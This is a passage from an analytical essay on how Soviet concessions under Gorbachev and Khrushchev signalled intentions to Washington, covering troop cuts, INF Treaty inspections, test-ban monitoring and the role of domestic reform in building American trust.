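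A Pentagon official working on the coming arms talks said that the six divisions did not remove American concerns and called them "a wart on a pickle". Other military sources worried more about the effect on NATO, whose members might grow complacent and spend less on defence. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was warmer, saying that the Soviet Union did not need such overwhelming numbers and that the cuts, if Moscow carried them out, would support its claim to have a defensive policy.

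Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, thought the Soviet promise to reorganise the remaining forces was "far more important than numbers on a chart", because a reorganisation that removed their ability to attack would make the Soviet Union less dangerous. His reasoning is close to the costly-signal model, which measures a concession by what a state with hostile aims would lose by making it.

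### When a state can disarm without endangering itself

Aspin assumed that observers can tell an army built to attack from one built to defend. Scholars of the security dilemma treat that as an open question, as they do whether attack or defence has the advantage (roughly, which of them gets more from the same resources). Many of them had thought reassurance easiest when the two kinds of force look different and defence has the advantage. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues instead that a state can safely reveal peaceful motives only when the two are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

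He argues that if offensive and defensive forces look alike, a state cannot give up the means of attack without also giving up some of its protection. If they differ but attack has the advantage, a state that limits itself to defence relies on the weaker kind of force, and an honest government that does this takes a serious risk.

When defence has the advantage, an honest state can disarm a little and remain safe, but every state, including greedy ones, has good reason to buy mainly defensive forces, so owning them proves little. Montgomery adds that a state has to make large concessions before its motives become visible, presumably because it loses little by giving up a few offensive weapons when attacks would mostly fail anyway. Cuts deep enough to show anything can weaken its defences. Only a neutral balance lets a state exchange offensive forces for defensive ones, stay about as safe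 as before, and give up something that an aggressor would want to keep.

These conditions are demanding, and Yoder doubts that the first is often met. He notes that the leading weapons of a period frequently serve for both attack and defence. Tanks are a good example, whereas river-crossing units are closer to being purely offensive.

The balance in 1988 was also probably not neutral. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, so no one was likely to invade it however many tanks it withdrew. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, observe that these weapons gave Moscow a margin of safety that made retrenchment easier to accept. In Montgomery's terms, this looks more like a defensive advantage. If so, his theory predicts that small gestures would fail and that Gorbachev would have to cut deeply into his offensive forces to be believed, which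 is roughly what happened.

### Khrushchev's troop cuts

Montgomery illustrates his argument with both Gorbachev's policies and Nikita Khrushchev's earlier military cuts. Khrushchev removed far more troops than Gorbachev did. According to Khrushchev's own figures, which the Swedish colonel Nils Lund reported in 1960, the Soviet armed forces were cut by 640,000 men in 1955, 1.2 million in 1956–57 and 300,000 in 1958. The total of 2.14 million was more than a third of the 5.8 million serving in 1955. Khrushchev then asked for another large reduction in January 1960.

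Yet Washington drew no lasting conclusion that Moscow had become peaceful. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, a study of how American officials read Soviet signals, finds that the Eisenhower administration saw the 1956 cut as modernisation for a nuclear battlefield, much like the changes already under way in the US Army. Officials also doubted the size of the cut because they were unsure how big the Soviet army had been. An American newspaper quoted in Taiwan Today similarly said that fewer soldiers probably meant more atom and hydrogen bombs, and that Moscow wanted the men for its farms and factories.

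Khrushchev's private reasoning largely supports the newspaper's account. *Khrushchev Memorandum to CC CPSU Presidium* (Khrushchev, 1959), a secret note to the Soviet leadership, proposed cutting between 1 million and 1.5 million men without waiting for other countries to do the same. Khrushchev wrote that the Soviet Union now had enough rockets to "virtually shatter the world", so it made no sense to keep a huge army as well. The cut "would not in any way cause damage to our defenses". He suggested replacing some regular units with part-time divisions, which would keep their weapons in warehouses near their home cities and could be flown to Germany in a few days. He also hoped that if the capitalist countries kept their big armies, the expense would drain their budgets and help communism win the economic competition. The leadership approved the proposal within a week.

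Khrushchev was giving up soldiers he considered obsolete, and he planned to keep the ability to reinforce Germany quickly. With the same rockets, the cuts would have appealed to a greedy Soviet Union nearly as much as to a peaceful one. He also had political aims. In March 1956 he told the Danish prime minister that once Moscow had reduced its forces unilaterally, it would be "hard for you to maintain NATO", because Western publics would stop supporting it.

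In the same secret note, where he had no foreign audience to impress, Khrushchev told his colleagues that the Soviet Union was not preparing to attack anyone. He may well have been sincere, but the troop cut he then announced was a poor signal, and American analysts had good grounds for discounting it. The CIA's *The Impact of Khrushchev's Troop-Cut Speech on Soviet Military Doctrine* (1960) concentrated on the doctrine behind the cut, under which rocket forces had become the main arm and the size of the army no longer measured Soviet strength.

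The contrast with Gorbachev has limits. Bowen finds that Washington recognised the 1960 cut as a genuine attempt at reassurance, partly because it was so large and so public. But Khrushchev suspended the reductions on 8 July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, as Real Time 1960s' *Tough Talk from Khrushchev* recounts. In the late 1980s, Soviet civilian writers who wanted unilateral cuts held up Khrushchev's cuts as a model, while a deputy defence minister, Ivan Tretyak, denounced them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At the Turning Point on Conventional Arms*.

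Khrushchev and Gorbachev differed mainly in what they cut. Khrushchev cut more than four times as many men from his army as Gorbachev proposed to, and left Western governments unsure what Soviet rockets were for. Gorbachev offered to disband some of the units that an invasion would have used.

### Could the Soviet Union afford to keep these forces?

Brooks and Wohlforth make the most thorough case that Moscow retrenched because it had to. Soviet growth had been slowing since about 1960 and fell sharply in the late 1970s. In the decade before Gorbachev took power, the American economy grew about 1% a year faster. Defence took roughly 40% of the Soviet state budget and 15% to 20% of national output, at least four times the American share, and its burden was still rising in the early 1980s. Subsidies to Eastern Europe were also growing. The technological gap was widest in computing, the field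 that mattered most for the next generation of weapons. In 1987 the Soviet Union produced 51,000 personal computers, while the United States produced more than 8.6 million.

Soviet leaders knew much of this. Gorbachev told the Politburo in October 1986 that the country would lose another round of the arms race "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities". The pressure predated his leadership. Leonid Brezhnev, who ran the country until 1982, lectured his generals about military spending, and he and his two successors held down its growth. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that the new foreign policy ideas of the late 1980s were largely a product of economic decline. The political scientist Robert English replied that they had neglected the reformers around Gorbachev. Their dispute is more relevant to change within the Soviet Union than to what it gave up through the arms cuts.

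If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, the Soviet Union gave up much less than it seemed to. A government that can't afford its army loses little by disbanding part of it, and even a greedy government would do the same in that position. Elsewhere, Wohlforth goes further and says that standard realist theories predict that a declining Moscow would do best to appease the stronger superpower. The economy also helps to explain why Gorbachev made the cuts unilaterally. The Soviet general staff wanted to keep its forces as bargaining chips for the coming talks, but the talks were likely to be slow, which would have delayed any savings.

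The usual reply is that a cut forced by need still removes the means of attack. If a hostile neighbour sells his rifle to pay the rent, you have learned nothing about his character, but he can no longer shoot you with it. NATO therefore had good reason to welcome the cuts whatever their motive. But this reply is incomplete because it addresses Soviet capabilities, while the objection concerns Soviet intentions. A country that disarms out of need might rearm once it can afford to.

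A better reply looks at which forces Gorbachev chose to give up. Brooks and Wohlforth try to explain why Moscow abandoned its old grand strategy, not why it gave up particular units. A greedy government short of money could have sent home construction troops, scrapped its oldest tanks, thinned out the garrisons furthest from NATO, and kept everything it needed for a fast attack. Boats and bridging equipment are cheap next to a tank army, so withdrawing them saves little but makes an attack much harder. So while poverty explains the cut of 500,000 troops well, it is a poor explanation for withdrawing the river-crossing units.

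Suppose, using invented numbers, that under severe economic pressure 90% of security-seeking governments and 70% of greedy ones would cut half a million troops. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so an observer who began with a 20% belief that Moscow was security-seeking should move only to 24%. If 60% of security-seeking governments but only 10% of greedy ones would withdraw the assault units, the ratio is 6, and that step on its own should move the same observer to 60%. The economic objection therefore greatly weakens the troop cuts as evidence that Moscow was security-seeking, but has little effect on the evidence from the withdrawal of the assault units.

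All this depends on Gorbachev doing what he announced, and on the assault units being as substantial as they sounded. He gave no numbers for them, so a cautious analyst in December 1988 could reasonably have put the ratio well below 6.

### Was Moscow only buying time?

Some also suspected that Gorbachev wanted a rest from the competition so that he could come back stronger. The Los Angeles Times commentary said he needed "breathing space", a period of lower military pressure in which to rebuild the economy. It judged him serious about reducing the Soviet threat, and warned only that he had not yet shown that he was spending less or completed the change to a defensive posture. The Heritage Foundation was more suspicious. It allowed that Gorbachev might want a genuine accommodation with the West, but said he might also want to divide the Western alliance in pursuit of the old ambition to dominate.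 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Benign New World* complained that Gorbachev had gained international goodwill "on credit", since his reductions had not yet begun, while the United States had already cut its defence programme by 11% in four years.

Parts of the speech did little to show that the Soviet Union would not rearm later. Gorbachev talked of converting the arms industry to civilian production, but for 1989 he promised only a plan and an experiment at two or three defence plants. A government that intended to rearm could easily have done the same.

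But the breathing-space argument is hard to reconcile with the argument from necessity. Yoder explains that a state with hostile aims has most reason to fake cooperation when it is rising, because waiting will give it more power to get its way later. A declining state has less to gain by waiting. For the deception to work, the Soviet economy had to recover, but Brooks and Wohlforth present evidence that its decline was deep and systemic. The more desperate Moscow's position was, the less the West had to fear from a return to competition. Anyone who held both views had to believe that the economy was weak enough to force the cuts yet healthy enough to pay for a new arms race fairly soon.

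Gorbachev hoped that reform would restore growth, and nobody in 1988 could be sure that it would fail. A Western government that took his hopes seriously had to consider what a richer Soviet Union might do in the late 1990s, perhaps under another leader. Disbanding six tank divisions and sending the bridging units home could not determine what that country would do, but it meant that a future leader who wanted to threaten Western Europe would first have to rebuild those forces and move them forward again, at considerable expense and with NATO watching.

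## Irreversibility and verification in the Soviet moves

The arms concessions Gorbachev announced could reassure Washington only if US officials could confirm that he had carried them out (verifiability) and he could not quickly or easily reverse them (irreversibility).

The less reversible a step is, the less checking it needs. If a government blows up a missile in front of foreign officers, one visit is enough because nobody can put the missile back together. If it promises to leave the missile in its shed, the officers have to keep coming back. How often depends on how fast the sender could undo the step and how fast the receiver could respond. If Moscow needed 36 months to rebuild a force and NATO needed 12 to prepare for it, a check every two years would give NATO just enough warning. If Moscow needed eight weeks to bring its tanks back and NATO needed five to get ready, NATO would have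 to check every three weeks. If the sender can undo the step faster than the receiver can respond, checking will reveal the betrayal too late for the receiver to prepare.

Even destroying missiles leaves some doubt. Officers who watch a hundred missiles explode know that those hundred are gone, but others may be hidden in a forest, or a factory may be making replacements.

### The test moratorium

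A pause in nuclear testing is very easy to reverse. Gorbachev extended the Soviet pause four times, until 1 January 1987, and then offered to continue it as long as the United States did not test. After an American test in early February, he said he was no longer bound, according to the newspaper report *Soviets to resume N-testing*. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February.

Washington had refused from the start to join the pause. American officials said that pausing was easy for the Soviet Union because it had just finished a busy series of tests. They also argued that nobody could verify a ban, as *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* reported in 1986. President Reagan instead invited Soviet experts to Nevada to watch a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American method that estimates the size of an explosion from the speed of the shock wave in the surrounding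 rock. His administration wanted each side to be able to use CORRTEX on the other's larger tests. This might have helped enforce an existing limit of 150 kilotons per test, but it assumed that both countries would keep testing.

A group of private American scientists set out to answer the objection about verification. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, describes their work in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987). On 22 May 1986 the council proposed to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that they jointly run seismic stations near each country's main test site. Within a week the Academy's vice president, Evgeny Velikhov, had the Soviet government's approval. The council raised about $1 million in three weeks, and American seismologists set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July.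 By the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site.

Three stations could show that monitoring was possible, but policing a ban would take far more. Cochran cites a calculation that detecting tests down to one kiloton would take 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, if the cheater muffled its explosions in large caverns. The Soviet Union also had a second test site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. On 1 August 1986 a tremor shook that area, where earthquakes are rare. Recordings from the region could not settle whether it was a secret test, but more distant recordings later showed that it was an earthquake, as Smith reported in *Geosciences*. Every such tremor raises the same doubt when a government could break its promise on any day.

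When Cochran's group invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose sites in Nevada for the American half of the project, the US administration delayed their visas, then barred them from visiting the sites unless they first attended a nuclear test and a CORRTEX demonstration. They refused, and instead worked in California, where they helped to pick the sites from maps, slides and rock samples. Cochran, who wanted a test ban and so was not neutral, accused the administration of being afraid of the truth. His criticism had some merit, because a government whose main worry was verification would have had good reason to welcome the stations.

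Soviet openness had limits too. Once tests resumed, Moscow insisted on shutting down the Kazakh stations before each test. A military officer flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments, and another official came the day after the test. Because the teams had trouble getting back to the stations, the instruments were off about half the time in the first weeks. But the council now received advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had never announced before.

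The moratorium was fairly weak evidence of peaceful intentions, since a greedy government with no urgent tests to run might also have paused. Letting American scientists live and work near a secret weapons site was stronger evidence, and harder to reverse, because Moscow couldn't take back what the Americans had learned about the rock even if it switched off their instruments. The rock mattered because Washington had accused the Soviet Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit. Seismic waves lose less energy under the Kazakh site than under Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looks bigger from a distance than an American one of the same size. The new stations could measure the difference by recording American tests, whose true size Washington knew. Cochran reported that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

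### The Stockholm inspections

In September 1986 the Soviet Union also accepted official inspectors. Under the Stockholm agreement, a country planning a military exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks had to tell the other 34 participants 42 days ahead. Any participant that suspected a breach could demand an inspection. The host had to admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request and give them 48 hours to inspect from the ground, the air or both. American officers made the first such inspection on Soviet territory, near Minsk, in August 1987.

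An army can gather for an exercise and then attack, so a single inspection would have proved little. The agreement therefore gave every participant the right to inspect the others year after year. But no country had to accept more than three inspections in a year, or more than one in a year from the same country, and hosts could keep inspectors out of restricted areas. These modest powers mattered mainly because earlier Soviet governments had treated foreign inspection as a cover for spying.

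### How the INF Treaty combined destruction with inspection

The INF Treaty went much further, requiring the two governments to destroy the missiles in front of each other's inspectors and then monitor each other for replacements.

The two sides began by exchanging lists of their missiles, launchers and bases. These lists, included in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), give the position of every base to the nearest second of latitude and longitude. The entry for Postavy, in what is now Belarus, records nine SS-20s and nine launchers. Each side had to update its figures every six months. In July and August 1988 inspectors checked the lists by visiting about 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones. They also measured and weighed samples of each type of missile so that later teams would know what to look for. According to Richter's *Implementing the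 INF-Treaty* (2021), the visits generally confirmed the declarations. Gorbachev was still hiding his defence budget at the time, so he was far more open about these missiles than about his armed forces as a whole.

*Elimination Schedules*, part of the American inspection agency's official history, explains that neither side could destroy a missile or launcher unless the other's inspectors were there to record it. Crews burned, crushed or blew up the missiles and cut the launchers apart. The treaty also let each side dispose of up to 100 missiles by firing them in the first six months, and the Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s this way while Americans watched. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The destruction could not be undone, but they had first removed the nuclear warheads and guidance parts, which the treaty let them keep, so the nuclear material was still available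 for other weapons.

Short-notice inspections then guarded against missiles returning to the old bases. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The visiting team gave at least 16 hours' notice but didn't name the site until between four and 24 hours after landing. The hosts then had one hour to stop any missiles or launchers from leaving the site, which left little time to hide a missile some 16 metres long. They had nine hours to deliver the inspectors, who could search for 24 hours. Each country used all 60 inspections it was allowed in the first three years, according to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, another chapter of the official history.

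The inspectors could visit only sites the other side had declared, including those it had since closed. Washington had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to find missiles hidden elsewhere. But the treaty also banned test flights, which are hard to conceal, and a hidden missile would have become less and less useful because crews could never practise with it.

The Soviet Union's newer long-range missile, the SS-25, made checking harder. It was legal under the treaty, but its first stage was much like the SS-20's and it travelled in a similar canister. Moscow was also converting some SS-20 bases to hold SS-25s. At these bases, American inspectors used detectors to measure neutrons from the warheads. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so their neutron patterns differed. If a reading differed from the standard by more than 50%, the hosts had to open the canister.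 The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened regardless of the readings.

Production needed constant checking because the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled SS-20s, was still assembling SS-25s. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, also from the official history, says each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other country, day and night, for up to 13 years. On 2 July 1988, 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people near the Urals, and 22 Soviet inspectors arrived at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The inspectors could not enter the plants, but they patrolled the perimeter and checked every departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

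The Americans at Votkinsk could also choose a missile canister and look inside it eight times a year. How useful this was depended on how many missiles the Soviet Union wanted to smuggle out. Suppose, hypothetically, that the plant shipped 80 missiles a year. Inspectors who opened eight at random would have a 10% chance of finding a single hidden SS-20, but about a 67% chance of finding at least one if ten of the 80 were SS-20s. The checks were therefore weak against a token violation but fairly strong against one large enough to matter, even without the scales and measuring equipment at the gate.

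CargoScan, a machine meant to produce an image of the missile inside each railcar, arrived late because the technology was complex and the two sides took a long time to agree on the details. According to The Moscow Times (2015), it was the only part of the verification system behind schedule, but Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty used the delay to argue that nobody could verify such agreements. A sender should expect critics who already distrust it to treat any gap in the checks as evidence of cheating, even when the cause is technical.

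The treaty was easier to undo than the destruction of the missiles. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice, and the right to inspect ended in 2001. Russia later developed a new banned missile, the 9M729, and deployed several battalions of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States began complaining to Moscow about it in 2013 and left the treaty on 2 August 2019. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) calls the agreement obsolete. But more than twenty years passed between the destruction of the last SS-20 and the first American complaints. The destruction was irreversible enough for Reagan and Bush, who needed to know whether Moscow could soon threaten Europe with these missiles again.

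### What American analysts could confirm in 1989

The cuts that Gorbachev announced in December 1988 came without inspections. Governments usually negotiate inspections as part of a treaty, so when one side acts alone, the other often has to check by its own means. A unilateral step can therefore be harder to confirm than a negotiated one, even if it is better evidence of the motives of the government making it.

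The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989), a secret memorandum that the US government later declassified, set out what American analysts knew by 1 September 1989. They considered the process roughly half finished in Eastern Europe, but much less advanced in the wider area from the Atlantic to the Urals:

| Force | Promised cut | Estimated cut by 1 September 1989 |
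|---|---|---|
| Tank divisions in Eastern Europe | 6 | 3 |
| Tanks in Eastern Europe | 5,300 (raised from 5,000) | Up to 2,800 |
| Air assault units in Eastern Europe | No number given | 4 |
| River-crossing units in Eastern Europe | No number given | 2 |
| Tanks, Atlantic to the Urals | 10,000 | About 1,600 |
| Artillery, Atlantic to the Urals | 8,500 | About 1,400 |
| Combat aircraft, Atlantic to the Urals | 800 | About 530 |

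The analysts judged that the withdrawal was real and would significantly reduce Soviet offensive power. They could see that tanks and whole units had left, including some of the assault units an invading army would have needed most. But some equipment from the river-crossing battalions had apparently gone to units staying in East Germany.

Changes inside the remaining divisions were harder to judge. Soviet commanders were keeping most of the artillery and troop carriers from the departing divisions and using them to strengthen the others. Each remaining division was losing two tank battalions, but tank divisions were gaining an artillery battalion, and artillery battalions were growing from 18 guns to 24. The analysts thought the changes might eventually bring in 2,000 more armoured troop carriers. Having more infantry and guns with fewer tanks suits an army preparing to defend itself, though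 such an army can still attack. The council expected a smaller force, built mainly for defence, that could mount limited offensives but would need a long mobilisation before a deep one. It did not know what final shape the force would take or how ready for combat Moscow would keep it.

The analysts also had trouble tracking the tanks after they left Eastern Europe. In January 1989 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had said that the Soviet Union would destroy all 5,000 of them. In May the chief of the General Staff reserved the option of keeping them, and in July the defence minister said that some were going to units inside the Soviet Union. The analysts found that relatively modern T-64s from Eastern Europe were replacing much older tanks in those units. They expected Moscow to destroy almost only old models, so the American sceptics who had asked about this in December 1988 were partly right. The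 withdrawal still gave NATO more warning of an attack, but NATO had to keep watching because Moscow could bring back any tanks it had stored instead of destroying.

Soviet spokesmen made the cuts look less honest than they were. The council thought that most of what the Soviet army was doing made military sense and roughly matched what Gorbachev's original speech had led it to expect. Many of the awkward questions arose because officials promised more after the speech than the army then did, and exaggerating a real concession gives the other side a reason to doubt all of it.

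According to an editors' note published with the National Intelligence Council memorandum, Bush administration officials who thought Gorbachev was sincere could find support in the memorandum. But its warning about a smaller and more modern Soviet force made advocates of American defence cuts more hesitant.

### The secret biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides for no routine inspections, and then secretly built a biological weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. The programme continued throughout the years of Gorbachev's concessions, and Soviet scientists were developing plague and smallpox as weapons while Americans were measuring railcars at Votkinsk. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the work only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad,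 defected to Britain in October 1989. How much Gorbachev knew, and how far he could control the people running the programme, is still disputed. The inspectors at Votkinsk could help to establish that the Soviet Union was keeping its promise about missiles, but their work provided very little evidence about its compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

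## Change at home, and the dispute over what persuaded Washington

Besides Soviet missiles and tanks, American officials watched how Moscow treated dissidents, newspapers and people who wanted to emigrate. Some of them later said that changes in this treatment did much to convince them that Gorbachev was different. It isn't obvious why these changes should have persuaded them, since a government can treat its own citizens decently and still threaten its neighbours, and many repressive governments leave other countries alone.

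### Why a domestic choice can be evidence about foreign aims

In *The Domestic Sources of International Trust* (2026), the American political scientists Michael Goldfien, Michael Joseph and Roseanne McManus argue that what a government wants at home is often correlated with what it wants abroad. The Cold War was partly a contest between political systems, so a Soviet leader who had come to value free expression probably had less reason to want the West defeated.

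A rival's fears determine which domestic choices reassure it. In May 1961 army officers under Park Chung-hee overthrew South Korea's elected government. Park had once had communist ties, and American intelligence could not rule out that he was a long-term communist agent. The new regime cracked down on communists and pushed through economic reforms by undemocratic means. By October the American ambassador wrote that the regime "offers much hope". The crackdown reassured Washington because it suggested that Park shared American aims, even though his regime was illiberal.

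Domestic choices also tend to have high payoff independence. Freeing a dissident has much the same result for a state whatever its rival does, whereas scrapping its tanks puts it in danger if the rival keeps its own. A government that badly distrusts its rival can therefore free the dissident even when scrapping the tanks would be too dangerous.

The authors add this idea to Kydd's game by giving the first choice a degree of independence, β, between 0 (the payoff depends entirely on the rival) and 1 (it doesn't depend on the rival at all). Suppose a security-seeking state is certain that its rival will cheat. With an independent choice, it still gets a share β of what it would have got from a cooperative rival. If k is again the damage from being cheated and L the gain from cheating a cooperative partner, the state expects

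- β − (1 − β)k if it cooperates, and
- βL if it cheats.

Cooperating is better when β is greater than k / (1 + k − L). With the paper's values of k = 0.9 and L = −0.1, the threshold is 0.45, the same as the level of trust needed for the large choice at the end of the game. The two match because a guaranteed 45% share of the benefits of cooperation is worth as much as a 45% chance of all of them.

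Above the threshold, a state no longer has to get the size of its first step nearly right. In the earlier example with trust at 0.2, a first arms cut separated the two types only if it was between about 37% and 40% of the size of the final choice. If both states' first choices are 70% independent, any first step larger than about half the size of the final choice will separate them. With trust at 0.1, where no arms cut would work, any first step larger than about a quarter of the final choice will separate them. A greedy state also can no longer use its best excuse, that it is holding back for fear of being cheated.

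When only one side has an independent choice to make, the model allows that side to go first, knowing that the other will not respond in kind until later. But the side going first must already trust the other moderately, because it learns nothing from watching a rival that would have held back anyway.

These results are strongest if greedy states dislike domestic reform as much as they dislike cooperation abroad. The paper finds that a moderate correlation is enough, but an observer learns less when it is weaker. If 60% of security-seeking governments and 20% of greedy ones would free the press, the likelihood ratio is 3, and seeing the reform raises an observer's trust from 0.1 to only 0.25, well short of the 0.45 needed for the large choice. But if reforms on both sides raised trust to 0.25, a first arms cut between about 47% and 62% of the size of the final choice would separate the two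 types, which no cut could do before. Domestic reform may therefore matter most because it makes arms control possible.

### Which Soviet reforms were hard to explain away

Gorbachev's main domestic policies were glasnost, which loosened controls on speech and the press, and perestroika, which introduced some market forces into the planned economy. In 1986 the authorities approved the release of *Repentance*, a film critical of Stalin. That December, Gorbachev let the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the country's best-known dissident, return from internal exile. New laws allowed private enterprise in 1986 and cooperatives in 1988. Goldfien and colleagues report that exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 to 80,000 between 1986 and 1988. At the Communist Party conference in June 1988, Gorbachev won approval for popular elections at lower levels of government and for more independent courts.

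The authors treat these reforms as having moderate to high payoff independence. That seems right for most of them, but a choice can be independent of the rival and still reveal little about foreign aims. The economic-necessity objection applies to perestroika at least as strongly as to the troop cuts, since a greedy government with a failing economy would also want its factories to work better. It also applies to part of glasnost, because Soviet leaders expected more open discussion to reduce corruption and waste. Economic necessity is a much weaker explanation for freeing Sakharov, since he could be expected to keep criticising the government and his return did nothing for production.

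Emigration is a harder case. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, invited the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, to give him a list of people who wanted to leave. The paper takes this as a sign that Moscow did not fear exploitation. But American law had tied trade benefits to freedom of emigration since the mid-1970s, so Moscow could hope for trade benefits in return, and a suspicious official could reasonably have seen the visas as part of a bargain.

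Khrushchev's record also suggests that change at home is not enough. In February 1956 he denounced Stalin's crimes to a party congress, and the authorities were releasing many political prisoners. He cut his army in the same period, yet Washington was not persuaded. One possible reply is that his thaw went less far than Gorbachev's reforms and created no institutions to protect it. In November 1956 he also sent tanks to crush an uprising in Hungary, which would have outweighed a good deal of liberalisation at home.

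### Four explanations and what each predicts

Kydd argues that large, costly foreign policy acts changed American minds. He drew his evidence from a wide range of politicians, commentators and newspaper editorials. *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh, 2007) summarises Kydd as arguing that the Soviet proposals of 1985 to stop nuclear tests and missile deployments had little effect on American beliefs. In this account, opinion shifted after Moscow accepted the American demand to eliminate all intermediate-range missiles, left Afghanistan, cut its conventional forces and let communist governments fall in Eastern Europe. Kydd called the INF Treaty the "first important costly signal". If he is right, trust should have risen little before late 1987 and then increased with each major act.

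Haas (2007), in *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, looked instead at the most important decision makers under Reagan and Bush. Haas compared when their views changed with when Soviet power, foreign policy, and domestic ideology and institutions changed. Their belief that the Cold War was ending followed the domestic changes most closely. It came once they thought both that Gorbachev was committed to core liberal values and that liberal institutions would probably protect those values. If Haas is right, freeing dissidents should have helped persuade these leaders, but they should not have concluded that the Cold War was ending until the reforms looked likely to last.

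A third possibility is that observers look at what the foreign leader is personally risking. Bowen argues that a country's sacrifices are often unconvincing because its leader can pass them on to the population. On this view, American officials would believe a signal when Soviet leaders gave up some control over domestic politics to send it, for example by going against the interests of the military or other members of the elite. American trust should then have grown after moves that made Gorbachev powerful enemies at home, whether they concerned weapons or the press.

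Others give the most weight to the relationship between the leaders. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, argues that the missiles would never have left Europe without the trust that Reagan and Gorbachev built after a rough start. This kind of trust should grow with repeated meetings, appear first among the people who attended them, and weaken when one leader leaves office.

These explanations overlap. A free election can be both a liberal institution and a threat to the leader who allows it, and each summit gave Reagan new information as well as more time with Gorbachev. But they make different predictions about when American officials would have changed their minds.

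### 1986 and 1987: reform before the treaty

Some American officials began to reconsider well before the INF Treaty. By April 1986 the US government was seriously discussing whether the Soviet Union was really changing. Shultz later wrote that Sakharov's release had affected even some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. Jack Matlock, the senior Soviet expert on Reagan's National Security Council, thought that Shevardnadze's changing attitude to human rights was "probably the most important contribution" to Shultz's belief that the two men had compatible goals. According to Matlock, by 1987 Shevardnadze was trying to change the system as well as arranging occasional visas.

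If these recollections are accurate, Kydd's explanation starts too late. But Shultz and Matlock wrote their memoirs after the Cold War ended, when it was easy to see the early reforms as the start of a larger change. Evidence from the time is somewhat thinner. Journalists covering Gorbachev's meeting with the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, in late 1987 noticed that she gave his internal reforms almost as much emphasis as the superpower talks. In early 1988 Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, wrote that Gorbachev, glasnost and perestroika had "undeniably improved the overall climate" for relations.

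Many conservatives were not impressed. Kemp, a Republican congressman, acknowledged in a May 1987 speech (*INF Arms Control*, 1987) that Moscow had freed a few prominent people, including Sakharov. But he added that the KGB was assaulting peaceful demonstrators, and cited a warning that new rules might cap Jewish emigration at 11,000 when half a million people might want to leave. Abroad, he said, Soviet forces in Afghanistan had grown to 120,000 and Moscow was still arming friendly dictatorships. He thought a few releases revealed little about Soviet aims while the war continued.

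The early reforms may therefore have worked best on people who were already open to persuasion. *Price of Peace* reports a similar pattern from two survey experiments on American public opinion of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals drove opinion further apart. This challenges the more hopeful view, which Walsh sets out, that a steady run of credible signals should bring hawks and doves to similar beliefs. But the public has far less information than officials. Reagan is also an important exception, because few Americans in power had needed reassurance more. In 1981 he had said that Soviet leaders reserved the right "to commit any crime, to lie, to cheat".

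### 1988: Reagan changes his mind

Just before Reagan visited Moscow in May 1988, the Soviet leadership published its proposals for the coming party conference. Matlock, by then the US ambassador, was "electrified" by them, and told Reagan the next day that the Soviet Union "will never be the same". On 31 May, standing in Red Square with Gorbachev, Reagan said his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to "another time, another era".

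The INF Treaty entered into force only the following day (Brookings, 2016), so the Soviet Union had not yet destroyed any missiles under it. The withdrawal from Afghanistan had begun that month, and the United Nations speech was half a year away. Reagan had changed his mind before Moscow had taken most of the steps on Kydd's list. Kydd's explanation can still hold if accepting the treaty and its inspections counted as a costly act, which is reasonable, since Soviet leaders had resisted both for years. But the timing fits the domestic explanation better, because Reagan had just heard about a major political reform. It also fits the personal one, because this was his fourth summit with Gorbachev.

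The party conference is the best evidence that change at home mattered separately. It dealt only briefly with foreign and military policy, yet it greatly affected American views of Soviet intentions. The CIA's senior Soviet analyst at the time later said that, before the conference and a leadership reshuffle in September, sceptics could still argue that the country would drift back to the old system. By the end of 1988 they could no longer dismiss the changes as talk. This fits Haas's finding that Americans were looking for institutions as well as good intentions.

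Gorbachev's changes at home fit Bowen's theory less well. By allowing elections and strengthening the courts, he gave up some control and threatened party officials, as the theory requires. But in the September reshuffle he removed several conservatives from senior posts, which probably made his position safer. If the analyst was right that the reshuffle reassured Washington, it did so by making the reforms more likely to last rather than by putting Gorbachev at greater risk.

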